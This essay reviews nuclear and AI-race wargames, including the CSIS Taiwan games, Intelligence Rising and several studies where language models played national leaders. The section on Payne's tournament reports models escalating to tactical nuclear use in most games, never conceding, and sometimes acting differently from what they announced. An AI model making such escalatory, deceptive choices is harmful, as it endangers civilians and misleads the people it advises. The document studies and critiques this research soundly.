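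The Taipei Times (2024) notes that the organizers wanted to find out what might push commanders toward nuclear use, not to measure how likely it was.

The pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when China's invasion was failing and defeat might have threatened the Communist Party's rule. Cancian and his colleagues call the temptation "gambling for resurrection", because leaders who expect to lose everything may take a desperate chance on winning. American nuclear superiority gave little protection against this. The Arms Control Association's *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* reports that the Chinese teams didn't factor that superiority into their calculations about deterrence.

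Three games ended in nuclear exchanges that destroyed cities in both countries. In five others, China kept a foothold on Taiwan after nuclear use. Lokmat Times describes one more, in which China struck Taiwanese forces, the United States responded with nuclear strikes on Chinese troops on the island, and Taiwan returned to the status quo. These add up to nine games with nuclear use, one more than Fang counts, so the press accounts of how the games ended are only approximately right.

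In two exercises described by CNAS (2023), nuclear threats at the start of the war did not mean that a nuclear attack was imminent. Both Chinese teams made such threats to keep the United States out, but neither felt a need to use a nuclear weapon early. One team later hit Guam with a low-yield nuclear weapon after American attacks on the Chinese mainland.

CNAS's *Over the Brink* (2024), based on two further exercises, finds that a long war could make limited nuclear use appealing to China and hard for the United States to manage.

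Pressure to use nuclear weapons can also come from the American side. Heritage Foundation's *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* describes an exercise set in 2030. Its organizers saw strong pressure for nuclear use within the region, more from the coalition defending Taiwan than from the invader. They also saw acute American shortages of precision conventional weapons, which may partly explain the coalition's greater pressure. But the scenario introduced nuclear escalation three weeks into the war, so the exercise can't show whether players would have escalated that far on their own. The organizers also judged that escalation could stay below a large strategic exchange, but they based this on one exercise.

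### Fear for submarines and command systems

A country can retaliate only if some of its weapons survive an attack and its leaders can still give the order to launch. AI might threaten both, by searching sonar and satellite data for missile submarines and by finding flaws in the software that carries launch orders. None of the exercises described here tests how players react to news that a rival's AI can find their submarines.

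Suppose China has four missile submarines at sea and an American AI has a 90 percent chance of finding each one in time for American forces to destroy it. If the searches are independent, the AI has about a 66 percent chance of finding all four. That leaves a 34 percent chance that at least one submarine survives to retaliate, which few presidents would accept. But the searches might not be independent, because a method that finds one submarine may well find the rest. Chinese leaders also wouldn't know how good the American system was, and might assume it could find every submarine.

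One fear is that a government in this position would use its weapons before it lost them. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) tested the equivalent fear about command systems in an experimental war game with 580 players. Some groups had a cyberweapon that could disable the enemy's nuclear command, some learned that their own command was vulnerable to such an attack, some had both conditions, and some had neither.

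Fear of their own vulnerability gave players no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first. The greater danger came from groups that had the cyberweapon, because overconfidence in it encouraged more aggressive campaigns against the enemy's nuclear forces. Less visibly, vulnerability encouraged players to automate the launch of their weapons or let subordinates order it, either of which makes an accidental launch easier.

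If the same pattern holds for AI, the leader may be more likely than the trailing government to start a nuclear crisis. If Washington trusted its AI to blind Chinese commanders, it might take risks it would otherwise avoid. Beijing might hold its fire but give submarine captains permission to launch if they lost contact with the capital. An American cyberattack meant to prevent a nuclear war could then cut that contact.

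CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* deals more directly with AI. In two exercises in early 2023, 29 players with at least ten years of national security experience advised a fictional nuclear power, Green, in a crisis with its nuclear rival, Purple. The organizers randomly divided the players into two groups. One group received an estimate of how far Purple had built AI into its military and government. The other knew that Purple had such AI but not how Purple used it.

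Purple's moves were scripted. It first pressured Green's ally, then launched a limited missile strike, then attacked Green's airfields, satellites and early-warning radars while threatening nuclear use. In the second and third rounds, players rated the risk that their response would cause nuclear escalation from 1 to 6. The two groups' ratings showed no statistically significant difference, but with only 29 players, a modest difference could easily have gone undetected.

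Their choices did differ after the largest attack. The informed group ordered limited strikes to leave room for de-escalation, while the uninformed group hit Purple's forces harder, hoping to end the crisis by escalating first. Not knowing about the rival's AI made players more aggressive, and the difference was statistically significant, but neither group used nuclear weapons.

Some players worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its AI working from outdated information and giving worse advice. CSIS warns that an attack that blinds a rival could set off a "dead hand", an automated missile-launch system like the one the Soviet Union built. An attacker that wanted only to delay AGI could also set one off if the data center it bombed processed the rival's warning data.

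The enemy's equipment in this exercise included AI, but the players were never behind in a race, and Green's future didn't depend on matching that AI. The exercise is therefore better evidence about the fear of an opaque rival than about the fear of a superior one.

Experiments can isolate other causes too. Andrew Reddie and Bethany Goldblum used an online war game called SIGNAL to study how the type of weapon affects nuclear use, giving low-yield nuclear weapons to some players but not others. Researchers could apply the method to submarines by giving every group the same war and arsenal, but telling only half that the enemy's AI could track their submarines. They would need to count alerts, advance permissions to launch and nuclear attacks separately.

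### When language models played the leaders

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, replaced the human players with three language models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The study is a preprint and had not been peer reviewed when Live Science covered it in *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*.

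Each turn, both models announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centers. Neither model saw the other's choice until both had decided.

At least one side sent nuclear signals in every game. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side reached the level Payne counts as tactical nuclear use, and in 76 percent at least one threatened a strategic attack. The table shows the results for each model. Each model filled 14 of the 42 seats in the tournament.

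| Model | Nuclear signals | Counted as tactical use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The figures for tactical use are probably somewhat too high. They include every action from a limited nuclear strike upward, and two of the higher actions are only threats to attack cities, so a model that went straight to such a threat would count as having used a nuclear weapon. Payne mentions three occasions when a state made a strategic threat without nuclear use.

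Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, the mildest being a symbolic gesture of restraint, and no model ever chose one. The most accommodating action the models took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times, or in 6.9 percent of their decisions. Opponents seldom backed down in response to threats and attacks, reducing their escalation after only 25 percent of the 268 moves at the level of nuclear signals or above.

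One scenario resembles a race for AI. Two states compete for the last accessible deposits of minerals that will decide technological leadership for a generation, and whoever holds more territory after 15 turns gets everything. GPT-5.2 was behind Claude on the last turn. It reasoned that "there is no future turn to recover", chose a limited nuclear strike and won. In another game of the same scenario, Gemini declared, "We will not accept a future of obsolescence," and threatened the enemy's cities.

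Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior more than the other models'. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of its six seats in games without a deadline and in all eight of its seats in games with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadline games also had different stories and stakes, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

### Why the models may have escalated

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to treating such games as evidence about nuclear crises between people. The results are data about language models, which learned from writing full of threats, deterrence and resolve. Governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, since their threats have to sound credible. They express their doubts in private meetings, and few records of those meetings are likely to reach a model's training data.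 Payne also presents the tournament mainly as a study of how models reason. In an earlier US–China game, language models had already acted more aggressively than human experts.

The game's rules may also explain the escalation. The side that escalated more in a turn gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. Threats against cities gained much less until one side had used a nuclear weapon, so a tactical strike could make later threats more valuable. The models saw only descriptions of the actions, without numbers, but they could see who was gaining territory. A human team playing for territory under these rules might also have learned to escalate.

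Some of the instructions came close to recommending nuclear use. In the first-strike scenario, each leader read in the briefing that the enemy might launch within hours and that success required decisive nuclear action. A model that followed this advice was acting in the role the organizer had assigned it.

Some of the escalation was accidental. Any nuclear-level move had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally becoming more extreme, and only the side that made the move knew the change was unintended. A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 such accidents and criticizes Payne's totals for including them without qualification. Accidents caused both strategic wars attributed to GPT-5.2 in the table, and Gemini's was the only one that a model chose deliberately.

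League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a very different result at first. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute, set their own goals and described their moves in their own words. The states carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, the players still found ways to de-escalate, this time without demonstrations. The players used nuclear weapons only after one side received the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms.

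League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in more than one way, so they don't claim to know what caused the change. But if the goal did cause it, the finding matters for exercises about AI, because telling each team to reach AGI first gives the players a reason to reject any compromise that leaves them second.

### Running out of time to avoid subordination

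Players turned to nuclear weapons more when they faced defeat than when they faced a hidden weakness. Groups that learned of flaws in their nuclear command had no immediate reason to strike first, and groups that didn't understand their rival's AI still kept to conventional weapons. But Chinese teams often used nuclear weapons when their invasion was failing. GPT-5.2 also escalated when a deadline was about to turn a poor position into a final defeat, though a language model is weaker evidence than human players.

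A rival's lead in AI could resemble either situation. If AGI is two years away, the lagging government's weakness may be temporary, and it can still spend money, steal secrets or negotiate, which suggests restraint. If the rival is a week from deployment, the government may see permanent subordination the way the Chinese teams saw the fall of the Party, which suggests a gamble. A government could move from restraint to gambling overnight if an intelligence agency wrongly reported that AGI was imminent.

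Even then, a nuclear attack would often be a poor tool. A Chinese commander losing at sea can use a nuclear weapon to sink the ships that are defeating him, but conventional missiles can already destroy an ordinary data center. If the AI project is underground or spread over many sites, however, a desperate attacker may think that only nuclear weapons would work.

Suppose a leader sees a 60 percent chance of permanent subordination if he waits. He believes a nuclear attack would remove that danger, but he is sure it would also bring nuclear devastation to his own country. If he counts that devastation as a loss of 100 points, he should wait unless he counts subordination as a loss of more than 167 points, which would make it much worse than devastation.

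Now suppose he believes that a limited nuclear attack has only a three-in-eight chance of bringing devastation. If Fang's count is right, three of the eight CSIS and MIT games with nuclear use ended in the destruction of cities, though eight games are too few to establish a real probability. His expected loss from attacking falls to 37.5 points, and he should attack if his loss from subordination would exceed 62.5 points. A leader who considers subordination less terrible than nuclear devastation might therefore still attack if he believes that a nuclear war can stay small.

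### How games stopped short of nuclear use

In seven of the 15 CSIS and MIT games, nobody used a nuclear weapon. Mark Cancian and his colleagues concluded that American diplomacy did much more than nuclear threats to dissuade Chinese teams from gambling. Chinese forces withdrew from Taiwan in five games, at least one of which involved nuclear use. Cancian compared the problem with the Cuban Missile Crisis, when a private American offer on missiles in Turkey gave Khrushchev a way to back down.

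In an Atlantic Council game set in 2032, China had no such exit. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, American and Taiwanese forces destroyed the reinforcements for a Chinese invasion, leaving Beijing with "no credible off-ramp to claim victory". John Culver, a former CIA analyst who co-wrote the study, said China was prepared to use nuclear weapons. This is his interpretation of the danger, and other Chinese teams in the same position might have accepted defeat.

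Players in *Algorithmic Stability* also looked for ways to de-escalate. They proposed asking a third country to mediate, and moving ships and aircraft away from Purple to show Green's intent. These moves couldn't succeed because Purple's script required it to escalate whatever Green did. The exercise shows that experienced officials propose such measures, but not whether a rival free to choose its response would accept them.

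In the calmest game of Payne's tournament, GPT-5.2 played both sides of a dispute over alliances. Neither side went beyond nuclear signals in 40 turns, even though one slowly lost territory. The game had no early deadline, so the losing side could always hope to recover later. A government that expected its rival to deploy AGI next month wouldn't have that hope. A promise to leave its borders alone also wouldn't address its fear that its submarines or command systems would soon be useless.

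A way out of an AI crisis may therefore have to protect the trailing side's ability to retaliate. CSIS recommends that nuclear rivals agree on rules for attacks on the systems that process information and support decisions, and that American and Chinese officials discuss automation before a crisis over Taiwan. A pledge not to disable nuclear command would fit this approach, though it would be hard to verify, like other limits on general-purpose AI. A government that believed the pledge could lose the race for AGI and still expect its nuclear weapons to prevent its conquest.

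## Do the patterns come from the world or from the games?

Teams in Intelligence Rising often attack on the last turn and break the treaties they have signed. Real governments might behave the same way, or the rules might push players into it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that governments in the game usually react to AI too late, but they built this pattern in by designing the game so that companies race ahead and create problems unless governments act early. The game therefore isn't independent evidence that real governments are slow, though they may well be.

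### Why players might attack at the end

Near the end of a game, a team is often about to deploy radically transformative AI. If the runner-up attacks because of the deployment, a real government might do the same. If it attacks because the game is about to end, we can learn much less from the pattern about real governments, since they have to face the consequences of the wars they start.

Whether teams know when a game will end could affect whether they attack. In a made-up example, a team that attacks gains 15 points immediately but loses 10 points in every later turn. If everyone knows the current turn is the last, the team gains 15 points and loses none. If each turn instead has a 75 percent chance of leading to another, the team can expect three more turns and a loss of 30 points, so it should hold back.

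The length of a turn may matter too. American elections come every two turns, or four years, so each turn covers two years. A team gets only two policy actions per turn. A real government that heard of a rival's plan to deploy could ask for a month's delay and watch what happened. A team on the final turn can also ask for a delay, but it has to decide whether to attack before it knows whether the rival will wait.

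The game's ending could also help explain why no team has delayed deployment over imminent safety concerns, since a team that waits on the final turn never gets another chance to deploy.

Victory conditions give players another reason to fight. States in Intelligence Rising can win by accumulating soft, hard or cyber power. The facilitators describe play as implicitly zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss, and say deception is to be expected in such a game. The AI players in League and Dawson's game used nuclear weapons only after one side received an explicit goal, and a victory condition might affect people similarly. The earliest versions of Intelligence Rising had no formal victory conditions, but the facilitators don't compare their outcomes with those of later versions.

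### How often teams really cheat

According to the facilitators, when teams agree on a treaty, at least one of them usually tries to break it. This can happen even if most teams keep their word, because the chance that at least one will cheat rises with the number of signatories. If four teams sign and each has a 20 percent chance of cheating, independently of the others, at least one will cheat in about 59 percent of games. The facilitators don't report how many of the signatories cheated.

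Cheating also has milder consequences for a player than it would for a government. A president who breaks a treaty may find that nobody will sign the next one, while a player can laugh about it with the other teams an hour later.

Players may also feel that they ought to do something. League and Dawson write that games give players a strong bias toward action that runs contrary to reality. People who have set aside an afternoon to play a president probably don't want to spend it waiting, and nobody dies if they order an attack. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* describes RAND's rival games of the 1950s, in which only the players of the more abstract version used nuclear weapons. This suggests that how real the victims seem affects what players do.

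### What keeps players calm

Other features of the games probably make players more peaceful than real leaders would be. A session lasts a few hours, so nobody has to decide about war after a week of poor sleep. Players have no relatives in the cities under attack. They have usually chosen to spend their time thinking about AI and its dangers, and they expect to discuss their decisions with the group afterward.

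Players also face little domestic political pressure. In Intelligence Rising, American elections are decided by a dice roll adjusted for unemployment, unrest and foreign interference, and US teams sometimes spend their actions on getting reelected. But players don't face a public demanding revenge for dead sailors or Politburo rivals waiting for the Chinese leader to look weak.

The players' own opinions may explain some of the calmer patterns. In almost every game, at least one team championed AI safety. The facilitators suggest that this could reflect players' personal views or a cynical attempt to gain soft power. They also found that players representing the Chinese government tended to prioritize safe AI, and took safety at least as seriously as the US team did. This may reflect the views of the British and American players who join such games more than those of Beijing.

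None of these calming features can explain the attacks on the last turn. If they matter, tired leaders under political pressure might attack more often than the players did. But we don't know whether the calming features outweigh the ones that encourage escalation, so we can't correct the results for either.

The facilitators ran some games online and others in person. They noticed that players in the same room were more engaged and often more creative, but didn't think this directly affected the stories that emerged. This is some evidence that the patterns don't depend on whether players meet online or in person, though both kinds of game used the same victory conditions.

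### Experts and language models in the same crisis

Another way to separate the effects of the game from those of the players is to keep the game the same and change who plays it. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) did this with national security experts and language models. The game is set in 2026, when a US carrier strike group meets many small Chinese maritime militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. Players advise the president on how to respond and how freely the navy should use a new AI-enabled weapon. The president's priorities are, in order, to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

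In the second move, players learn that the weapon has killed members of the Chinese militia. This happens whatever they recommended in the first move, so the game can't show whether caution would have prevented the deaths. But every team faces the same kind of crisis, which makes their choices easier to compare.

Lamparth and colleagues randomly varied the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training. In the second move, they also varied whether China was trying to escalate or to maintain the status quo.

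An earlier version of the study covered 107 experts in 21 teams and two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The latest version has 214 experts in 48 teams and three GPT models. For each setup, a model simulated 80 games. The models and the experts never played against each other.

The researchers recorded which of 21 possible actions each team chose. In the latest version, the three models matched the experts on 16, 10 and 9 actions. A match means the researchers found no statistically significant difference in how often the model and the experts chose the action. With only 48 human teams, the study could easily miss a modest difference, so these counts may overstate how closely the models resembled the experts.

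The earlier version reports that in the first move, GPT-3.5 was more likely than the experts to let the weapon fire automatically, while GPT-4 was more likely to use it only for automated targeting. Both models also had a stronger preference than the experts for holding fire unless fired upon. Lamparth and colleagues judged the models more ready to escalate than the experts in this move, but saw no clear pattern in the second. In that move, the models were more likely to recommend increasing defense production and offering economic incentives.

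GPT-3.5 recommended firing at Chinese vessels about 23 more times per 100 games than GPT-4 did. It also recommended firing more often when its instructions included the president's priorities, even though one of those priorities was avoiding escalation. It may have given more weight to protecting American lives, which came first on the list.

The models were poor substitutes for particular kinds of leader. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the results. In the discussions the model wrote, players made short statements and rarely disagreed, which the researchers call a "farcical harmony."

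Two results bear on whether games create their own patterns. China's posture changed what both the experts and the models chose, so players were responding to the rival as well as to the rules. But the procedure alone also changed how aggressive a model was. The same model in the same crisis behaved differently depending on whether the researchers asked it to write out the discussion first or just state the team's choices.

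The models learned from what people have written about crises, so they may have picked up the experts' ideas. Agreement between people and models therefore doesn't prove that the rules of the game are responsible.

### The same kind of crisis from the Chinese side

The Hoover Institution's archive has an entry for what is probably the same game, *AI GONE AWRY Game* by Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas. It lists sessions from August 8, 2023 to November 19, 2024, in which people from government, the military, industry and universities decided how to use a new AI tool in a US–China crisis over Taiwan. All three researchers also worked on *Human vs. Machine*, though the entry doesn't mention that study.

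Hoover was still running games of this kind in fall 2025, when Keating (2026), a correspondent for Vox, took part in one. His account, *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, describes a session in a Washington conference room where congressional-style political staffers and China policy specialists played vice chairs of China's Central Military Commission. They advised Xi Jinping on whether to turn on an AI system that could coordinate the defenses of a whole fleet.

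The group was bipartisan, and none of its members had to answer to Beijing.

Although the system had reached 95 percent accuracy in tests, every group required a human to give the final order to fire, and none changed this as the crisis grew more dangerous. In the script, the system malfunctioned and killed Americans anyway. American politicians and media then called for payback, which added some of the domestic pressure that other games leave out.

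The groups' agreement suggests that people are reluctant to let an AI fire on its own, but the game may have made the players more cautious. Players in a war game about an untested AI weapon can guess that it will fail.

### When the human team was more aggressive

George Mason University adapted Hoover's scenario for an exercise in December 2023, and the AI was the cautious player. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes the simulated crisis, in which an American destroyer loses power in the Taiwan Strait and Chinese forces block other ships from helping it. Two versions of a senior White House committee, one played by people and the other by GPT-4, managed the crisis separately. University staff played China and responded to each committee in turn.

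The human committee threatened force, launched offensive cyber operations, imposed broad sanctions and escorted ships running a Chinese blockade. It used diplomacy mainly to set red lines. GPT-4 recommended high-level talks and tried to limit the confrontation, but late in the game, when Chinese forces were building up, it signaled a willingness to escalate.

China backed down when it faced the human committee, but when it faced GPT-4 it attacked the Taiwanese islands of Kinmen and Matsu in preparation for an invasion. Jaffer and Jones think the committee's aggressive signals and GPT-4's cautious ones influenced China's decisions. If so, the result supports the view that firmness deters. But the committee had decided not to use force to defend the islands, so China may have been responding to a threat that was partly a bluff.

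The exercise ran once, and Americans played China. These players weren't fully separated from the human committee, even during its meetings, so they may have known more about its resolve than a real rival would. Jaffer and Jones acknowledge these problems, along with the lack of a proper control group. GPT-4 also did not answer some of the organizers' questions.

In other studies, the models played aggressively. Lamparth and colleagues thought their models were more willing than experts to escalate in the first move, and nearly all of Payne's games between models reached tactical nuclear use. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) points out that the regimes in Payne's scenarios often faced a first strike or annihilation, whereas the George Mason exercise began with a disabled ship. These studies used different models, scenarios and ways of asking for decisions,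 so they can't establish whether language models are more or less aggressive than people.

### An old argument at RAND

People who run crisis games have argued for decades about what they can learn from them. In 1964, Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones used RAND's internal mail to circulate drafts about the strengths and weaknesses of crisis gaming. According to *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), a blog post about the exchange, Schelling defended the technique. Levine thought the issues were still relevant when he republished the drafts as *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991).

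All three had first-hand experience with the method. Schelling had run the Berlin games, and the acknowledgments of a RAND memorandum list Jones as a principal in another series of crisis games and Levine as a participant. That memorandum, *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964), covers how a game's structure affects decisions and how escalation in games compares with escalation in real crises. The AI exercises therefore face a problem that RAND was already studying in the 1960s.

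Schelling wrote that games and exercises could help people "think through critical details under hypothetical circumstances," in a passage Lytwyn quotes in *Understanding Future Conflict Escalation Dynamics with Analytic Gaming*. A single run can be enough to help in this way. At George Mason, GPT-4 suggested evacuation plans, humanitarian aid and a campaign against Chinese propaganda, none of which the human committee had considered. Committee members said afterward that if somebody had raised these ideas, they would probably have considered them and often adopted them.

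Games are harder to use for forecasting. In 1962, RAND played a game called SAFE six times, with two sides planning their military forces for the next ten years. *A Retrospective Look at Some Strategy and Force Evaluation Games* (Brown and Paxson, 1975) compared those plans with what the United States and the Soviet Union actually built. Unforeseen changes in policy and technology were among the main reasons they differed. SAFE had no role-playing, and RAND hadn't intended it as a forecast. But an AI exercise set several years ahead faces the same difficulty, and AI may change faster than missiles did.

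A single game of Intelligence Rising can therefore show a government one way a treaty might fail, such as a company cheating without its president's knowledge. To learn how often this would happen, we would need many games and some reason to think the players resemble real leaders.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

Organizers could start by telling some groups which turn is the last and having others roll a die after each turn to find out whether play continues. In half the games of each kind, a team would be ready to deploy its AI well before the end. If runners-up attacked whenever a rival was about to deploy, even with years left to play, the rules about the ending couldn't explain it, and the commitment problem would be a more likely cause. If attacks came mostly on a known last turn, the game would be the better explanation.

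Changing one move at a time would show which moves matter. *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World* (Niblack and Kanter, 1990) describes an earlier RAND game designed so that researchers could record the play, change a key variable and run it again. An AI exercise could vary a chip embargo or a call to the other leader in this way, keeping everything else the same.

Such tests would need many more games than most organizers run. Suppose an embargo raised the share of games with an attack from 30 to 60 percent, a very large effect. Researchers would need about 84 games, half with the embargo and half without, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual level of significance. That is almost twice the number in the Intelligence Rising study, which covered 43 games over nearly four years. At that study's average game length, 84 games would take about 390 hours.

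League and Dawson point out that language models could run hundreds of games in hours, but repeating a game with one model also repeats that model's biases. A sensible compromise would be to use several models to find out which rules seem to change the results, then test only those rules with people. The tests with people matter because the models played much the same way whether they were assigned to be pacifists or sociopaths.

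Chinese participants would help show how much of "China's" behavior comes from the Americans and Europeans who usually play it. Jaffer and Jones mention the risk of mirror imaging, or assuming that a rival thinks as you do. Hoover's scripted format would suit a comparison, because retired Chinese officials and American China specialists could take the same Chinese roles and face the same events. The Americans could also predict the officials' choices beforehand. If their predictions were usually wrong, we should trust the existing games less as evidence about Beijing. The officials might be guarded in front of foreigners, so some sessions should take place in China with Chinese organizers.

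Publishing move-by-move records would be the easiest improvement, and it could start with games already played. After some games, the Intelligence Rising facilitators filled in forms recounting the main events at each stage, and they wrote reports to clients for about a quarter of the games. With the players' names removed, these documents could show when teams attacked and whether they were behind at the time. Records of future games should also include every dice roll and facilitator ruling, so that readers can tell what a team chose from what the organizers decided for it.
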